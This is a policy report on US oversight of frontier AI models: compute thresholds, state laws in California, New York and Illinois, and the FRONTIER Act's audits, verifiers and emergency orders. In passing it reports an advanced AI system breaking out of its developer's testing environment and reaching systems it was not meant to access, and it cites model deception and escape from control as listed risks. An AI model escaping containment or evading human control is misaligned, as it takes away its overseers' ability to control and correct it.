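# Oversight of the Most Capable AI Models and the Race with China in US Policy Proposals

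## What frontier AI oversight is and how it reached Congress

Frontier AI oversight consists of the laws, bills and official practices aimed at the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, most of the binding law so far is state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Congress has several bills and drafts before it but has enacted none. The federal executive branch has relied mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies.

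### Models, compute and tests

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute needs a more precise definition, and many statutes and bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. People often confuse this total with operations per second, which measure a computer's speed.

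The threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order set thresholds of 10^26 total operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum, so training would take longer.

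Outside researchers know of few models above the line. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three of the models it tracked were above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures appear in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Anthropic's Mythos, the model that did most to change federal policy that spring, is not among the three, either because it took less compute or because Epoch had no figure for it.

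Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. The 2023 order gave three examples of worrying abilities: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A capability evaluation tests for abilities like these. Testers might give a model a piece of software with a known flaw, ask it to break in, and record how often it succeeds. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

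A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) distinguishes this plan, which covers the company's most advanced models, from a model card, which describes the capabilities, limitations and test results of a single released model. Many of the laws and bills also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it). Some also require an audit, in which an outside body checks whether the company's precautions are adequate and whether it follows its own framework.

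Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in these texts. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main House bill of 2026, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes a discriminatory hiring tool, however many people it harms, and a chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice.

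### Why only a handful of developers

Supporters of frontier rules want to regulate only the models that could plausibly cause mass harm. CSIS points out that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep making models larger and more capable. A rule confined to those firms spares the start-up that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model, and it falls on companies that can afford compliance staff. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, made a similar argument when the bill came out. In a statement from his office, he praised the bill for focusing on the largest developers and most advanced models, and said it would both protect against catastrophe and give industry clear rules.

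The best-known objection comes from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a frontier bill in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones or more so, and that a law covering only the expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

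This argument has some merit, since efficiency gains can put abilities once limited to frontier models into much cheaper ones. But judging each system by its actual risk requires testing it first, and new models are usually tested late. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. Lawmakers have mostly kept the compute threshold for that reason, while arguing over what to add to it.

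### How a US rule is made

A federal statute is the slowest route and the most durable. It needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

An executive order is quicker than legislation because the president signs it alone. But it can only direct federal agencies to use powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the executive, and the next president can cancel it in a day. The 2023 order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply for national defence.

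Agencies can also make rules if a statute authorises them to. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Bullock considers rulemaking power the most valuable part of the federal bills. A statute can require companies to publish a safety framework, but an agency with rulemaking power can define an acceptable one and revise the standard as the technology changes.

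States can also legislate for companies that do business within their borders, but federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can set a federal "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, or a "ceiling", which stops them from going further. An executive order cannot strike down a state statute on its own, so President Trump's order of December 2025, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), worked indirectly. According to CSIS, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

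### From the 2023 order to the summer of 2026

The 2023 order was the first federal attempt at frontier oversight. Companies training models above 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require anyone to hold back a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a White House notice to Congress (2025). CSIS describes the 10^26 threshold as still the reference point for most state bills.

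California had by then tried much stricter regulation. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some costly modified versions of existing models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to keep the ability to shut down models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have put duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a de facto national standard, and the technology industry lobbied intensely against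 it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its focus on large developers. In his veto message, however, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He then commissioned an expert report, and a year later signed a Wiener bill with lighter duties, SB 53, which centres on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. SB 53 focuses on large developers at least as much as the vetoed bill did, because it kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test of $500 million. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with a 2026 law that adds mandatory audits.

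In 2025, however, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It dropped the proposal, but the administration spent the following months trying to stop such laws by other means.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted its release. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, and the administration for the first time considered government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke publicly of a process in which developers would release models only after proving them safe. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. It set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It also replaced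 compute with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities as the test for which models qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government abandoned the voluntary approach for at least one company. It used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Whether the decision was wise depends on how serious the underlying vulnerability was, which Bullock leaves open. He objects that officials improvised with powers nobody had designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Of the arguments for a statute that do not depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is, this episode is probably the best.

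On 4 June, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the four, Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited an incident from that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not meant to access. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

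### The midterms and the position on 6 December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker of the House in January. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, which matters for state AI laws.

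It is hard to say how far AI caused this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers the same day. Voters angry about electricity bills and those afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer. A September AP-NORC poll is clearer evidence of opinion on the technology itself. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though that does not show support for any particular bill.

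The new majorities fall 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any frontier statute needs either President Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

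As of 6 December, there is no federal statute on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte has not joined; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the draft of six months earlier. According to AP, lawmakers have not yet agreed on preemption or on which core ideas belong in a final law.

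The debate has sorted itself into five positions, which overlap, and many people hold more than one.

- Disclosure with audits. The largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and outside auditors check their work. The FRONTIER Act is the main federal example.
- State lawmaking. States keep writing frontier rules, and Congress either stays out or sets only a floor.
- Government testing or approval. Officials examine a model before its release and can block it. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.
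- Voluntary commitments. Companies make promises to the White House, as six chief executives did in an accord with Trump in September, and the executive steps in case by case.
- Rules aimed at something other than frontier models. Some proposals regulate particular uses of AI or make companies liable for the harm their systems do. Others go after superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence; Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have a bill to ban its release.

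## Disclosure and independent audits for the largest developers

The FRONTIER Act would require the few largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to hire outside auditors to check their work. Developers could still build and release models without permission, and the government could halt a model only in an emergency.

The sponsors made their case in a joint release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte wants rules that keep pace with the technology without undermining innovation. Trahan stressed public confidence that companies are developing powerful models responsibly. Franklin liked that the bill ties coverage to research spending. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had backed the June draft to help improve it, and prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state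 patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

*What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) collects comments from supporters outside Congress on why the bill should rely on auditors instead of detailed rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued that rules written into a statute will fail because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rather have verifiers compete for business and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of micromanaging how companies develop models. A press office selected these comments, so they tend to be favorable. The advocacy group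 Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in its statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI, 2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) sorts developers by computing power and then by money. The lowest tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

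| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; an annual audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
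| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A licensed verifier on retainer, reporting at least every six months |

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The sums include affiliates and cover three years, so $1 billion averages about $330 million a year and $10 billion about $3.3 billion. A developer must pass both the spending and revenue tests to move up. The revenue test hardly matters for a conglomerate such as Google, because it counts revenue of every kind. But a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent.

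Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model, and again after any substantial modification. The report includes basic details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the developer. More importantly, it covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. But the bill requires this only for assessments made under a safety framework, which developers in the bottom tier need not have, so they could comply without reporting anything about catastrophic risk.

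Internal use does not trigger a report either, since the bill counts a model as deployed only when a third party gets it for purposes other than development or testing. A company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public learned anything about it. The bill separately requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers in all tiers must also report critical safety incidents, including those involving unreleased models, generally within 72 hours.

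The reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules. A developer that violated the reporting requirements could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The US Attorney General could sue to collect, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file that names its main owners and contacts. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete filing. The fine for not having a statement on file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very small for a company that spends billions. Officials and the public would learn from the registry who the large developers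 are and who owns them.

### Plans that developers write themselves

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework for all their frontier models. In it, they must explain how they set risk thresholds, test models against them, and use the results to decide on release and internal use. They must also cover outside assessments, the security of model weights, incident response and internal governance.

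A company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. The penalties add to this problem because the bill makes it a violation for a company to breach its own framework, so a precise promise ("we will not release a model that scores above X on this test") is riskier to make than a vague one. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. It must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

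The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Much depends on how strict these requirements are, but the bill specifies only the topics they must cover. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this rulemaking power as "narrow" and explains that frameworks would have to conform to the minimum requirements. However, the bill's section on frameworks, which carries the fines, does not mention the minimum requirements. A company that failed to meet them would probably raise this omission in court.

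Each year, an auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, though the company can forbid copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

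This would catch a company that promised to test whether every model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, but it would do much less about a company that promised too little. In the middle tier, the only outside checks on whether the plan is good enough are the government's minimum requirements and any assessment the plan provides for.

Parts of the bill are also loosely drafted. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies AI auditing, supported the bill but asked its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The rules on redaction could be clearer. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the audit report, while another entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

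### Verifiers and the test they apply

Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess developers' risk management. Unlike the compliance audit, the IVO judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. Its review also covers models the company uses only internally.

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. This raises questions of government capacity, namely whether enough independent verifiers exist and whether the department could judge them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post on the bill, points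 out that a single line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary's position.

The IVO sends its reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. A redacted version of the report goes on the company's website. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

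The IVO measures all this against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. One natural reading is an expected-value test, which a model passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

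Critics can fairly call this vague. The bill has no method for estimating p, and estimates for a new kind of danger are mostly guesswork. It also has no common unit for comparing deaths with profits, and it doesn't specify whose benefits count. That omission matters because many of the gains would go to a model's owners and users, while a pandemic would kill people who had never heard of the model.

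The test may also be lax, even with perfect numbers, because it compares a model's total expected benefits with its total expected losses. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily if its expected benefits are $50 billion. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $500 million in expected losses, and any sensible regulator would want it, but the model passes without it. American negligence law often applies a more useful test, which is whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost.

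Defenders can reply, as Freedman does, that the detail belongs in the licensed plans. An IVO has to commit to particular benchmarks and methods, the Under Secretary has to approve them, and several IVOs could try different approaches. This argument has some force, since a number written into the statute in 2026 might be outdated by 2028. Still, Congress would be leaving the hardest question in the bill, how much risk of mass death is acceptable, to private firms and one appointed official, with little guidance.

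A company that fails the test faces mild consequences unless the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The company must respond to recommendations in writing, but the bill itself does not require the company to carry them out, though the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. A developer whose precautions were judged inadequate could publish the redacted report and release the model anyway. Hashim and colleagues criticise Trahan's later revision for having "no binding federal safety standards", and the July text has none either. Short of an emergency, the pressure to act on a bad report would have to come mostly from publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

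The bill does give IVOs a reason to be frank. An IVO loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Lawsuits are a much weaker threat, because an IVO is immune from claims over a catastrophe except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

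None of this would start quickly. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have up to a year to hire an IVO, counted from when the department licenses the first suitable one. Even if that happened on the day the rules came out, the deadline could fall about eighteen months after enactment, and the first report might take another six months.

### The emergency order

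The power to stop a model has no such delay and applies to developers in all three tiers. It belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
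2. A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It can suspend the model entirely or restrict particular users, uses or means of access, and it must state the conditions for lifting it. It expires after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show the developer the information behind the order, and it bears the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports it.
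4. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that gives facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal, for up to 90 days more, requires a new finding.
5. The developer can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

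A developer can also ask the Secretary at any point to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones.

Without a renewal, a model could be off the market for up to 135 days. For the first 45 days, no court could hear the developer's case unless it raised a constitutional claim, and the hearing would take place inside the department that issued the order. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and a company stopped by mistake could permanently lose customers. The alternative is to leave a dangerous model running during the legal dispute. If the danger is imminent, the sponsors' choice seems right because the threat to many lives outweighs the harm to a company, and the short expiry dates limit the damage from an error.

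The fine for breaching an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the ordinary amount, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs.

How rare such orders would be depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions would require the Secretary to find only that a material risk exists now, which is a much lower bar than finding that a disaster is about to happen. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, but until one did, a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a decent argument from the text.

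The bill balances this power with an exclusivity clause. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block an attempt. The clause seems to respond to the improvised order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But it might not have prevented that order, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials who relied on export controls and cited only foreign access could argue that the clause did not apply.

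### Anthropic's alternative: ask a judge first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), along with the "Advanced AI Framework" that the company published in June. The proposed rules would apply to a developer of very large models if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

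A developer needs to meet only one of the financial tests in Anthropic's framework, so the framework covers a different set of companies from the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing, but the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not. A developer that spent $600 million a year and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because it would spend $1.8 billion over three years, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it.

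Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the developers, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, which H.R. 9925 does not.

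The proposals differ most in how the government could stop a model. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

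Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it had to withdraw a model in June without a hearing. Its proposal is still a reasonable answer to the worry that an administration might use emergency powers against a company it dislikes, but it could take longer to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model is unavailable while the company argues its case. Under Anthropic's draft, it would presumably stay available while Commerce argues for stopping it. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the judge must rule and how much proof Commerce needs. That proof could be hard to find, since Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused harm on the scale the draft requires. The first request to a judge would therefore probably rest on test results and forecasts.

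### From the June draft to Trahan's revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the first part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft from June. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (FPF), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft also contained a voluntary federal programme for testing models, disclosure rules for layoffs caused by AI and a study of content moderation. The sponsors dropped these provisions in July.

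They also changed the frontier provisions. The draft had defined large developers only by revenue, as those earning more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. Lowering that threshold and adding a spending test brought in companies that spend heavily before they earn much. The July bill also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post. It added the public registry and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. But it dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which FPF had noted.

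Opinion shifted mostly because the new version narrowed preemption. Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. He called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. The consumer group Public Knowledge also came to support the bill, according to a later release from Trahan's office. AVERI still worried that state laws would lose their force before the federal replacements were ready.

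The bill then stalled in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. After an incident that summer involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language to the bill on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside the environment where its developer runs it.

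After the midterms, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would override only state laws weaker than itself, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does most of the work of building its successors. The July bill covers internal use of models in general but has no specific rule for automated AI research. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of the new version on 19 November, but no full text had appeared ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It is therefore too early to know whether she has fixed the drafting problems in the emergency order or the benefit test.

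Trahan is the revision's only formal sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that she was still talking to Obernolte. They described the rival SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan proposal of the three, which implies that Franklin and Houchin, the other Republicans on H.R. 9925, had not joined her either. The July bill, with three sponsors from each party, is still pending. From January, Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where they will have 56.

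## State frontier laws and whether Congress should override them

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted much of what the FRONTIER Act would require. A federal bill has to settle what happens to these state laws, and people who otherwise mostly agree are divided on that question.

### The idea behind the California law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, took no side on any particular bill and proposed an approach known as "trust but verify".

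*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. One way out, it suggests, is a law designed mainly to produce evidence. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws later.

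Three weeks after the report, Wiener rewrote his pending bill, SB 53, around this approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in New York and Michigan had also shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic check on whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough". Ziosi's report, which is friendlier to the law, still concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure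 that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### What the three laws require

New York and Illinois took the core of their laws from California's. The shared provisions include the 10^26 threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer", which counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

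Apart from audits, a large developer's duties closely match those in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. It must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and it may not make materially misleading statements about any of this. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a few basic facts about each new model. But each law's main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would not face a fine under it.

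| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
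| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Agency's power to write rules | Only to recognise federal reporting rules | Broad | None explicit |

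These penalties are small. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, gives whistleblowers fairly strong protection. Employees can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law, and if they sue over retaliation and win, the court can make the company pay their legal fees. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem while training a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

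SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature would still have to enact any changes.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amending act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, so descriptions of the first version are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, still lists a threshold of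 100 casualties and a test of $100 million in computing costs for New York, but neither number is in the new text.

New York and California require nearly identical frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but only New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. New York's new office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. These differences could matter for a company like xAI. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. New York might be able to demand more, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

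The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) is now law, but its duties have not yet begun. The bill passed both chambers almost unanimously in May, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The legislature sent it to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June, and he signed it on 6 July. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register and the whistleblower protections apply. The text sets no later start date for the duties to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, so they should begin then too.

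The audit that starts in 2028 closely resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier but is slightly broader, because the auditor checks compliance with the law's entire disclosure section as well as with the developer's own framework.

Bullock thinks the provision is well designed but expects it to work badly. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. The act requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, and no Illinois agency has explicit power to define those terms. A state could fix part of this by setting standards for auditors. California moved toward this in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry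 of auditors with standards for their independence.

### The record so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with any record of compliance, and the record is short. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

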